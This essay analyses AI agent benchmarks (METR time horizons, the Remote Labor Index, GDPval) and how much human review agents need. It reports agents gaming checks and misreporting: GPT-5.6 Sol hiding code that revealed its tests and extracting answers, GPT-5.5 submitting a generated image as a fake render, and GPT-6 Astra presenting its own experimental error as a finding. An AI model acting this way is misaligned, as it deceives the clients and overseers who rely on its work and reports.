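METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the measure and argued that agents often struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for single steps. The original suite had 170 tasks, only 14 of them eight hours or longer. In January, METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks, 31 of them that long, but agents almost immediately became too capable for it to measure well. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the February estimate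 for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports METR's results on a new set of tasks. Some are estimated to take people far longer than the old tasks, and some are more open-ended. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If a work week means 40 hours, the best agents have already reached a level that Cotra, of METR, gave only about a 20% chance of being exceeded by the end of 2026.

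A program can check the answers to most of METR's earlier tasks. AI companies can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer passes the check. This training is much harder when nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, so Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs.

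Press accounts of the second task differ. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that METR rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. METR's own grade is the better guide, and by that grade the best agents now just about meet the standard. Both of Newsroom America's statements may be right, because a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that a research team would use.

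For an employer, "borderline" means that someone competent still has to read the designs and decide which are worth using. For this kind of work, METR also has no equivalent of the 3.6-month doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI reached a similar verdict on its own work, where none of six models met its standard for an employee.

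### What a 40-hour horizon implies at higher reliability

An agent that fails half the time is of limited use unless its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Using only the 50% horizon to estimate how long a task can be at 98% success requires an assumption about how failures arise.

The simplest assumption is that every hour of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of getting through a task of length t is then 2^(−t/H), and the horizon at a success rate q is

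t = H × log₂(1/q).

If an agent's 50% horizon, H, is 40 hours, its 80% horizon is 40 × 0.322, or about 13 hours, and its 99% horizon is 40 × 0.0145 hours, or 35 minutes. The table compares these figures with those from a METR-style curve with the same 50% horizon and a β of 0.5.

| Success rate required | Longest task with constant risk per hour | Longest task on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
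| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 98% | 70 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |

The choice of curve affects which tasks are worth reviewing. In the earlier example where an error cost $500, review stopped saving money once the agent was right 92% of the time. With constant risk, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours is that reliable on tasks of up to 4.8 hours. On the other curve, it is that reliable only on tasks of up to 81 minutes. An employer who knew only the 50% horizon couldn't tell whether to review a three-hour task.

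Measured 80% horizons have tended to be shorter than constant risk predicts. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. Under constant risk, the 80% horizon would then be 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. Some of that gap probably comes from the logistic curve used to estimate the horizons. In a March note on modeling choices, METR (2026) found that this curve is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks, which tends to make it too shallow. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both of the largest changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes, close to the roughly 60 minutes expected under constant risk.

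Repeated runs of the same task are better evidence. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on each run, all six runs would succeed on only one task in 64 and all six would fail on one in 64. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent, which had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome, whereas a curve based only on how long tasks take people predicts about 60%.

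A 50% success rate at some length therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. Length predicts well which tasks those are, but tasks of the same length also differ in kind. OpenAI's figures for its own research work suggest this too. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would square the success rate, so the 46% unaided completion rate on tasks of two to four hours would fall to about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI measured 35%. The same assumption puts the 80% horizon at around 50 minutes, but figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes. Success on real work drops early and then declines slowly, as it would if agents found some short tasks hard and some long ones easy.

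Since tasks differ in kind, an employer will usually do better to keep a record for each kind of task and supervise the kinds that fail than to check every few hours, as it could if risk were constant. Even with these records, the employer would struggle to confirm very high reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure.

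### Statistical criticisms

The horizon depends on how long the tasks take humans, and those times are less reliable than the chart suggests. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier suite, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. Kwa acknowledges that most of the longer tasks, which now matter most, have no timed attempts. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, published anonymously, points out that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of a task the contributor wrote and 10 hours for the hard version.

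*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) estimates how uncertainty in the human task times affects the time horizons. Random error widens the confidence intervals by only 14%, but systematic error matters more. If the recorded times were too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR's method also discards the evidence from failed human attempts, such as when a person gives up after ten hours, which suggests that the task takes longer than that. Taking these attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

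The doubling time is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, because an error that lengthens all the human times by the same factor raises every agent's horizon by that factor and doesn't affect the growth rate. ErnestScribbler identifies one bias that could change the doubling time and that METR's public data can't rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times would understate the length of those tasks in particular.

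Nguyen and Fithian question the standard curve's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same difficulty for an agent. They estimate the relationship from the data instead, and find that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Their models predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard curve did on all 12 of their measures.

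This mostly changes the estimates for older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the new curves and the standard one are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian's warning about the future is more serious. Their longest tasks took people up to 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. The November suite includes tasks in this range, so the step from a 40-hour horizon to an 80-hour one could be much larger or smaller than the step from 10 to 20.

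The 80% horizons are the least reliable figures. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the 80% point separately, and Kwa notes that an agent can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on hard tasks. METR's March note suggests that the correct figures could be up to twice as long. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, thinks the published figures are about ten times too long, because the hard tasks at any given length pull the horizon down more than the easy ones push it up. A tenfold error seems too large for the best agents, whose curves changed little when Nguyen and Fithian allowed for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Still, two informed critics disagree about the direction of the error, and this matters because 80% is closer than 50% to the reliability an employer needs.

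Another criticism of METR is that it compares agents with a fixed success rate, although people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks on which an AI system is more reliable than METR's human testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison is fair for an employer, who would otherwise give the work to a person who might also fail. But METR's testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so their failure rate probably exaggerates how often a company's own staff would fail.

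None of these critics shows that progress is slow. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth. Moss doubts that the data can distinguish exponential growth from other kinds, but thinks the error at 80% would shift forecasts by no more than about a year. The horizon is good evidence that agents can do more and longer checkable software tasks alone each year, but it doesn't reliably show whether an employer can leave a particular agent alone with a particular ten-hour job.

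### Whether a failure calls for a person

METR tests agents working without people, so their failures show what agents can't yet do alone. Those failures are evidence that agents need oversight only if a person's involvement would have prevented them at a reasonable cost, which depends on why the agent failed.

An agent may lose track of a long task, or build on an early mistake until the whole result is wrong. It may complete the wrong task because its assignment was vague. It may also lack a working tool or a fact about the codebase that any employee would know. METR found in earlier research that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that agents had to do by looking at a screen than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. Giving such an agent direct access to the data could fix more failures than giving it a supervisor. A fuller brief could supply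 the missing facts, and would take human attention only once, when someone writes it before the work starts.

Agents can overcome some failures by trying again. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success and a program could recognize success, three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. The results for GPT-5 suggest a lower figure. Suppose instead that an agent always completes a third of tasks, never completes another third, and has a 50% chance on each run of the rest. It would then complete 50% of tasks with one attempt, 62.5% with three, and at most two-thirds with any number. A person could help most with the tasks the agent never completes, although a better model might also solve them.

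Retries also depend on a check that the agent can't fool. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In some runs, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR could not settle on one horizon for the model because the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. An employer that kept retrying until the tests passed would sometimes accept work that had passed by cheating. METR includes human reviewers in its own procedure for this reason.

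Agents fail more on ordinary work than METR's benchmark predicts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's account of how its tasks differ from real ones. None involves other autonomous agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize a single mistake. All are scored automatically, which tends to exclude work that requires value judgments. Naam used another index of AI ability to estimate how recent models would do on METR's tasks. The estimated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios compare an extrapolation with real data, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even if the true ratios were a third as large, an employer that relied on the benchmark to decide what to leave unsupervised would badly overestimate its agents.

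Failure on a long benchmark task is only moderate evidence that an agent needs oversight, since a retry, a tool or a better brief will fix some failures. Judgment tasks provide stronger evidence, because an agent whose designs are close to the minimum standard produces some that fall below it, and for now only an expert can tell which.

### The same long tasks with and without checkpoints

Employers often handle long tasks by having someone review the agent's work at set checkpoints. Simple arithmetic suggests that this could help a lot. If an agent completes a 40-hour task half the time, and its risk of failure is constant throughout, it gets through each of ten four-hour stages 93.3% of the time. If someone catches every failed stage and has the agent redo it once, the success rate rises to 99.6% per stage and 96% for the whole task. If the checks catch only half the failed stages, the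 whole task succeeds 70% of the time. A single perfect check at the end, with one retry of the entire task if it failed, would give 75%.

The stages need a good check, and the arithmetic is the same whether a person or a program provides it. Constant risk is also too generous an assumption, because an agent that can't do a stage will usually fail it twice. An experiment could replace these assumptions with results. It would put the same long tasks through three arrangements:

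- The agent works alone from the assignment to the final result.
- The agent stops at fixed checkpoints, where automatic tests and a second AI system review the work and send back corrections.
- The agent stops at the same checkpoints, where a person reviews the work with the help of the same tests and AI system.

All three arrangements should use the same model, tools, brief and computing budget, though the first may use its budget for retries. Every task can go through all three because a benchmark task can restart from scratch, unlike a customer's order or an employee's assignment. Each human supervisor should see a given task only once, since someone who has watched it fail knows where to look. Judges should grade each result without knowing which arrangement produced it. Repeating runs adds little when most tasks have the same outcome every time, so the money is better spent on more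 tasks.

Suppose that testers run an agent on 100 tasks of 40 hours each, once unaided and once with human checkpoints. It succeeds both times on 45 tasks, fails both times on 25, succeeds only with the checkpoints on 25, and succeeds only without them on 5. The success rate is 70% with checkpoints and 50% without. If checkpoints made no difference, a split as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. If the checkpoints take two hours of a supervisor's time at $80 an hour, they cost $160 per task, or $800 for each additional success.

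That seems cheap next to the $3,200 it would cost to pay a person for 40 hours. But if the automatic checkpoints reach 65% at little cost, the supervisor adds only 5 percentage points. Each additional success then costs $160 ÷ 0.05 = $3,200, and the employer might as well have a person do the failed tasks from scratch. The need for a human checkpoint depends on how much it adds to the automatic ones, so a test that omitted them would exaggerate that need. Distinguishing 65% from 70% would take several hundred tasks, so most testers would have to use shorter tasks of perhaps eight hours.

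The pattern of results would also show what the person contributes. If one checkpoint at the planning stage gives nearly all the benefit, the agents mainly lacked facts or a clear goal, and employers should try a better brief before hiring supervisors. If the benefit comes from later checkpoints and grows with task length, the agents are accumulating mistakes that they don't notice. Testers should run tasks with checkable answers separately from tasks requiring judgment, because the automatic checkpoints are likely to do much worse on judgment tasks. For judgment tasks, the experiment can show whether help along the way is worthwhile, but it can't show that employers could do without an expert at the end, because experts grade the finished work.

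## Whether finished work is good enough to accept

An agent can finish a task without help and still hand in work that nobody can use, which someone then has to repair or redo. The share of finished work that people accept unchanged is therefore another sign of how much oversight agents need, though it depends heavily on the standard they apply.

Three standards for judging finished work are common. A program can test the work, for instance by checking that code runs or that a file has the right format. A grader can compare the work with another result and say which is better. Or a paying client can accept the work without asking for anything further, which is the standard an employer usually needs it to meet.

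The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* includes a job on which these standards give different verdicts. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model with no textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted that as the render. A program that checked for a 3D file and an image of the right size would have passed the work, and a grader who looked only at the pictures might well have preferred it. A client who opened the 3D file would have seen that the picture did not show the design and would have rejected the work.

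### The Remote Labor Index

The bathroom job comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI. It comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring whether a client would accept the work. Its developers bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork, at an average of $41 each, and added some projects from elsewhere. The benchmark has 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, product design, audio, game development and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Together, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

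The agent gets the brief and the files, works alone and hands in a result. Three people then compare it with the professional's work and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, so each pass is a project the agent completed without human help.

The researchers first scored the work against detailed checklists, but found that a deliverable could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. An overall judgment avoids that problem but depends more on the judges. Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the first agents failed nearly everything. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. If they each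 accepted 41% at random, they would agree only about half the time, so a new agreement figure for today's agents would be much more informative.

Judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, so a client who uses the work for weeks may find flaws the judges missed. The researchers did audit every deliverable that passed, which protects against wrongly accepted work but not against wrongly rejected work.

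Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the reasons for rejection in roughly 400 evaluations. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had several of these faults. The failures included a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs, and a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next.

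An employer doesn't need a person to catch an empty file or a video that is far too short, because a free automatic check can do it. Childlike drawings are harder to catch automatically, because somebody has to judge what a client would think of them.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best automation rate has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year. The table's last column shows each rate as a number of projects.

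| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Many accounts give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety has since revised the figure to 15.8%, which is also the score on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard.

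The latest scores come from Anthropic's comparisons for Fable 5.2, released on November 9. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, roughly 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 percentage points either way. Fable 5.2's lead is much larger than that margin, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only one project apart.

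News about what agents can't do goes out of date quickly. In June, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported that agents rarely met professional standards on a new Scale AI benchmark. The best published RLI score is now about ten times what it was then.

Some of the improvement comes from better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. But conditions probably don't explain most of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer time limit and more software than the first agents, but it scored under 4%. In July, three models ran under broadly similar conditions and scored between 6.3% and 15.8%, although Fable 5 had a budget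 of $150 per project and the others had $50.

Another change in July was a second AI agent that acted as a critic. It opened the files, checked them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. This makes the remaining failures better evidence that agents need human oversight, because they remained after another AI had reviewed the work.

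The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equally, so it can differ from the share of work, by dollar value, that agents can do. Manus did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, but those projects accounted for $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate on RLI is not lower on projects that take humans longer, unlike their success rate on METR's software tasks. Agents still fail at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but take only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

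Even at 41.3%, a client gets more unacceptable work than acceptable work. Someone also has to identify the acceptable work, and the agents are poor at this. The Center for AI Safety notes that they tend to be overly optimistic about their own output.

### Why AI judges accept too much

An employer could have an AI system decide which work is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work from four earlier models, close to the 3.3% that people had accepted. They then had it judge work from two newer models.

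| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge accepted 43 of the 240 projects (17.9%), while people accepted 15. This means people had rejected at least 28 of the 43 projects the AI judge accepted, or 65%. For Opus 4.8, the share was at least 56%. An employer who sent clients everything the AI judge approved would mostly be sending work that a person would have rejected.

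The center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake render, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect its geometry, and an AI model that can't operate the software reliably won't do that. The critic may also have contributed. If agents revise their work until one AI system approves it, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones that a second AI system is also likely to overlook.

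The AI judge did much better at ranking the models, and its order correlated closely with the human one (0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). It would therefore be useful for choosing between two agents, but not for deciding whether a particular piece of work is ready for a client. OpenAI's automatic grader for another benchmark, GDPval, came closer to human judgment. It agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, but OpenAI still says it can't fully replace them. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which an AI system can read without operating design software, so AI reviewers may be more useful for office work than for animation.

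### Office work

RLI's mix of projects could make agents look worse than they are at office work. The researchers needed work that judges could inspect in a web browser, so they left out categories such as back-end development, and the projects lean heavily towards design, video and audio. GDPval and APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, cover more of what people do in offices. The table is based mainly on Brand and Burnham's comparison of the three for Epoch AI.

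| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 projects, mostly with visual output | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Origin | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts devised them | Experts devised them and made them hard for AI models |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
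| Grading | People compare the result with a professional's | People compare the result with a professional's | An AI model checks the result against a list of facts |
| Best score | 4% in February 2026, 41.3% in November | 74% in February 2026 | 30% in February 2026, 75.5% on the current leaderboard |

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and only 2.5% on RLI, although with different settings. Some of that gap must come from the kind of work, since language models are better with text than with 3D models and video. GDPval's tasks are also shorter, and its standard is lower. Its graders say which result they prefer, and the 74% includes ties. A grader can prefer an agent's report to a professional's and still want changes to both, so clients wouldn't necessarily accept 74% of the work without revision.

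More recent GDPval results are harder to interpret. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 leads GDPval-AA, a version by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with a rating of 1861. The rating compares models with each other, so it doesn't measure how often Opus 5's work matches a professional's.

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard ranks Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 first on APEX-Agents, with 75.5%. Mercor has revised the benchmark since February, so some of the rise from 30% may come from changes to the tasks. An AI model does the grading here too, but checking for specific facts, such as the right net present value, is much easier than deciding whether a client would like a video. The larger limitation is that a memo can contain all the required facts and still be too disorganized to send.

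Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on all three benchmarks would not show that agents can automate whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent gets one complete set of instructions and hands in one result. At work, people often need several conversations with a client to find out what the client wants, and they have to know their company's policies and strategy. APEX-Agents adds some realism by including irrelevant files and half-finished projects, but its instructions are still complete. If agents do score highly, Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

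The argument is convincing about jobs, since RLI excludes work that involves clients or a team, such as tutoring and project management. It is less convincing about the individual projects, because an employer who can write a complete brief doesn't need an agent that can work without one. But the time someone spends writing the brief counts as oversight, and none of the three benchmarks measures it.

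Agents fail at more than design and video. Some office work is also much harder for them than GDPval suggests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of especially valuable work, including finance, law, chip design and software engineering. The best model scored only 12% when the benchmark was released on November 2, a week before Fable 5.2 came out.

### Small fixes and complete redos

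The automation rate doesn't distinguish between a rejected project that needs a five-minute correction and one that is worthless. The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's engagement ring much better than earlier agents' attempts, but unprofessional because its prongs were crudely rounded. A jeweler might fix those fairly quickly, but an animator who receives an 8-second video when the project calls for 8 minutes still has to make nearly all of it.

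Some benchmarks give partial credit, but a partial score doesn't show how long a person would need to finish the work, because the missing steps may be the hardest ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports results from OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% with partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the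 runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. To fix this, someone has to notice the error, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusion.

Epoch's result slightly understates what agents can do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually does acceptably on the first try. Agents will fail every task in a set that excludes the ones they can do. Epoch now partly automates the chart-making step in its daily work, which is stronger evidence about that task than a benchmark score would be.

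A more useful measure would be human repair time per accepted deliverable. A professional would repair or redo each rejected result, whichever was quicker, until the judges accepted it. Testers would then divide the total human time by the number of accepted deliverables. The table shows why this measure is more useful, using invented figures for two agents that each do 100 projects of 11.5 hours.

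| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as delivered | 41 | 41 |
| Accepted after one hour of repair | 49 | 10 |
| Redone by a person in 11.5 hours | 10 | 49 |
| Human repair time per accepted deliverable | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours |

Both agents have an automation rate of 41%, but an employer couldn't tell from that rate alone what kind of person to keep for each one. Before counting the time spent checking, agent A saves 86% of the human work and agent B saves 50%. Agent A still needs someone who can make quick corrections, while agent B needs someone who can do the whole job.

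Repair time has to include the time spent understanding the agent's work. A professional who opens an unfamiliar 3D model may need an hour to find out how it fits together before changing anything. Testers who start timing at the first edit would underestimate how long the repair takes.

### How often people's work would pass

Clients also reject professionals' work or ask for changes. An automation rate of 41.3% would be much closer to professional performance if professionals passed the same test 50% of the time than if they passed 95%. Mazeika and colleagues use the professional's work as a fixed standard, in effect giving professionals a score of 100%.

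That standard is probably higher than what a client can usually expect. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and they supplied samples of their own past work. The researchers then cut the 550 initial projects to a much smaller set, partly based on quality. The freelancers may also have been able to ask their clients questions, while the agent has only the brief. Because the professional's work is the reference on the scoring scale, judges know which result came from a person and may favor it.

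Testers could measure a human baseline by hiring a second professional to redo a sample of the projects, with the same brief and files as the agent and no contact with the client. Judges would compare the agent's work and the professional's with the original, without knowing which was the agent's. At RLI's average price, 100 projects would cost about $63,000. That sample would be large enough to estimate the human acceptance rate to within about 10 percentage points, which would distinguish a baseline of 50% from one of 90%.

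If the second professionals passed 90% of the time, Fable 5.2 would have less than half their acceptance rate, and its failures would be strong evidence that agents need people for this kind of project. If they passed only 50% of the time, most of the apparent gap would come from incomplete briefs or demanding judges, and clients would have to check a professional's work nearly as carefully as an agent's. The first result seems more likely, since few freelancers could make a living if clients rejected half their work, but 100 commissions could settle the question.

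Testers should also measure how long the second professionals' rejected work takes to repair. A client may reject a person's work for its style, which takes an hour to change, but reject an agent's because the picture of a bathroom doesn't match the agent's own 3D model. If agents' work were rejected no more often than people's and took no longer to repair, employers would have no reason to supervise agents more closely than freelancers on this kind of work.

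## What human checking catches and what it costs

A human reviewer may miss an agent's mistakes or add new ones, so an agent that makes mistakes doesn't necessarily need a reviewer. The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer finds. The false correction rate is the share of sound work that the reviewer makes worse. The supervision ratio measures how much human time oversight takes, as hours of agent work per hour of human attention.

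Suppose an agent hands in 100 deliverables, 20 of which contain an error. A reviewer finds and fixes 12 of the errors (a catch rate of 60%) but introduces errors into 4 of the 80 correct deliverables (a false correction rate of 5%). Clients receive 12 faulty deliverables, 8 with errors the reviewer missed and 4 with errors the reviewer introduced. Review reduces the number of faulty deliverables by 8, although a log of changes would show 16 corrections.

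If k is the catch rate, f the false correction rate and e₀ the agent's error rate, review lowers the error rate by

e₀ − e₁ = k × e₀ − f × (1 − e₀).

An employer has to weigh this improvement against the cost of review. The improvement shrinks quickly as the agent gets better, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct work to spoil. The table shows what the same reviewer would contribute with better agents.

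| Errors in 100 deliverables | Fixed by the reviewer | Spoiled by the reviewer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.75 | −1.75 |

When the agent's error rate is below f / (k + f), which is 7.7% here, this reviewer does more harm than good, even if the review is free. But the formula weights all errors equally, and stopping one dangerous error may be worth spoiling several page layouts.

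### Agent alone, person alone and both together

Like the Alibaba experiment, many studies have no group in which the AI works alone, so they can't show what the person contributes.

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on combinations of people and AI. As *READY or Not* (2026) summarizes it, the combinations did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. This suggests that adding a person to a stronger AI often makes the results worse. It is not an argument against using AI, because a combination can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone. The experiments are older than today's agents, and an average over so many tasks is a poor guide to any one of them.

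In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a way to combine human and AI checking that worked. They built an AI system that searches the web to judge whether a sentence is accurate, and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They sampled its verdict 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the verdicts agreed. In the combined arrangement, people judged only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and the AI's verdict stood for the rest. The last column of the table gives the accuracy figures as numbers of sentences.

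| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% | 478 |
| Several people, by majority | 80.6% | 372 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% | 205 |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% | 167 |

Letting people overrule the AI in every case would have added well over a hundred wrong verdicts. But on the 280 uncertain sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so letting people decide those improved overall accuracy. When people could see the AI's evidence, they removed 29% of its errors while reviewing 15% of its work.

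Even perfect reviewers would have caught less than half of the AI's 236 errors, because about 125 were in sentences it was confident about, and nobody checked those. The human verdicts were majority votes among an average of 5.5 people per sentence, more than most employers would pay for. But the raters were online workers chosen for general competence, and professional fact-checkers might have done better.

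The type of help also mattered. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on the AI too much, including when it was wrong. Showing them only search results and quotations avoided this. But as the raters gained practice, even this evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. An employer who tests a review arrangement once, with new reviewers, could therefore misjudge how it will perform six months later.

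*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a larger benefit, but from a different comparison. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who never responded to the case, and reviewers must check whether the claim meets a list of requirements. In a sample of 204, reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without one, and over 25% faster. The figures imply that accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, so the assistant removed nearly half of the reviewers' errors. This is good evidence that courts should give reviewers the assistant, but whether human review is still needed depends on how accurate the assistant is alone.

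### Reviewers who approve too readily

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. It describes each step it takes, shows screenshots and asks for approval before irreversible actions. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got 16 wrong, including 10 of 12 on the aquarium passes.

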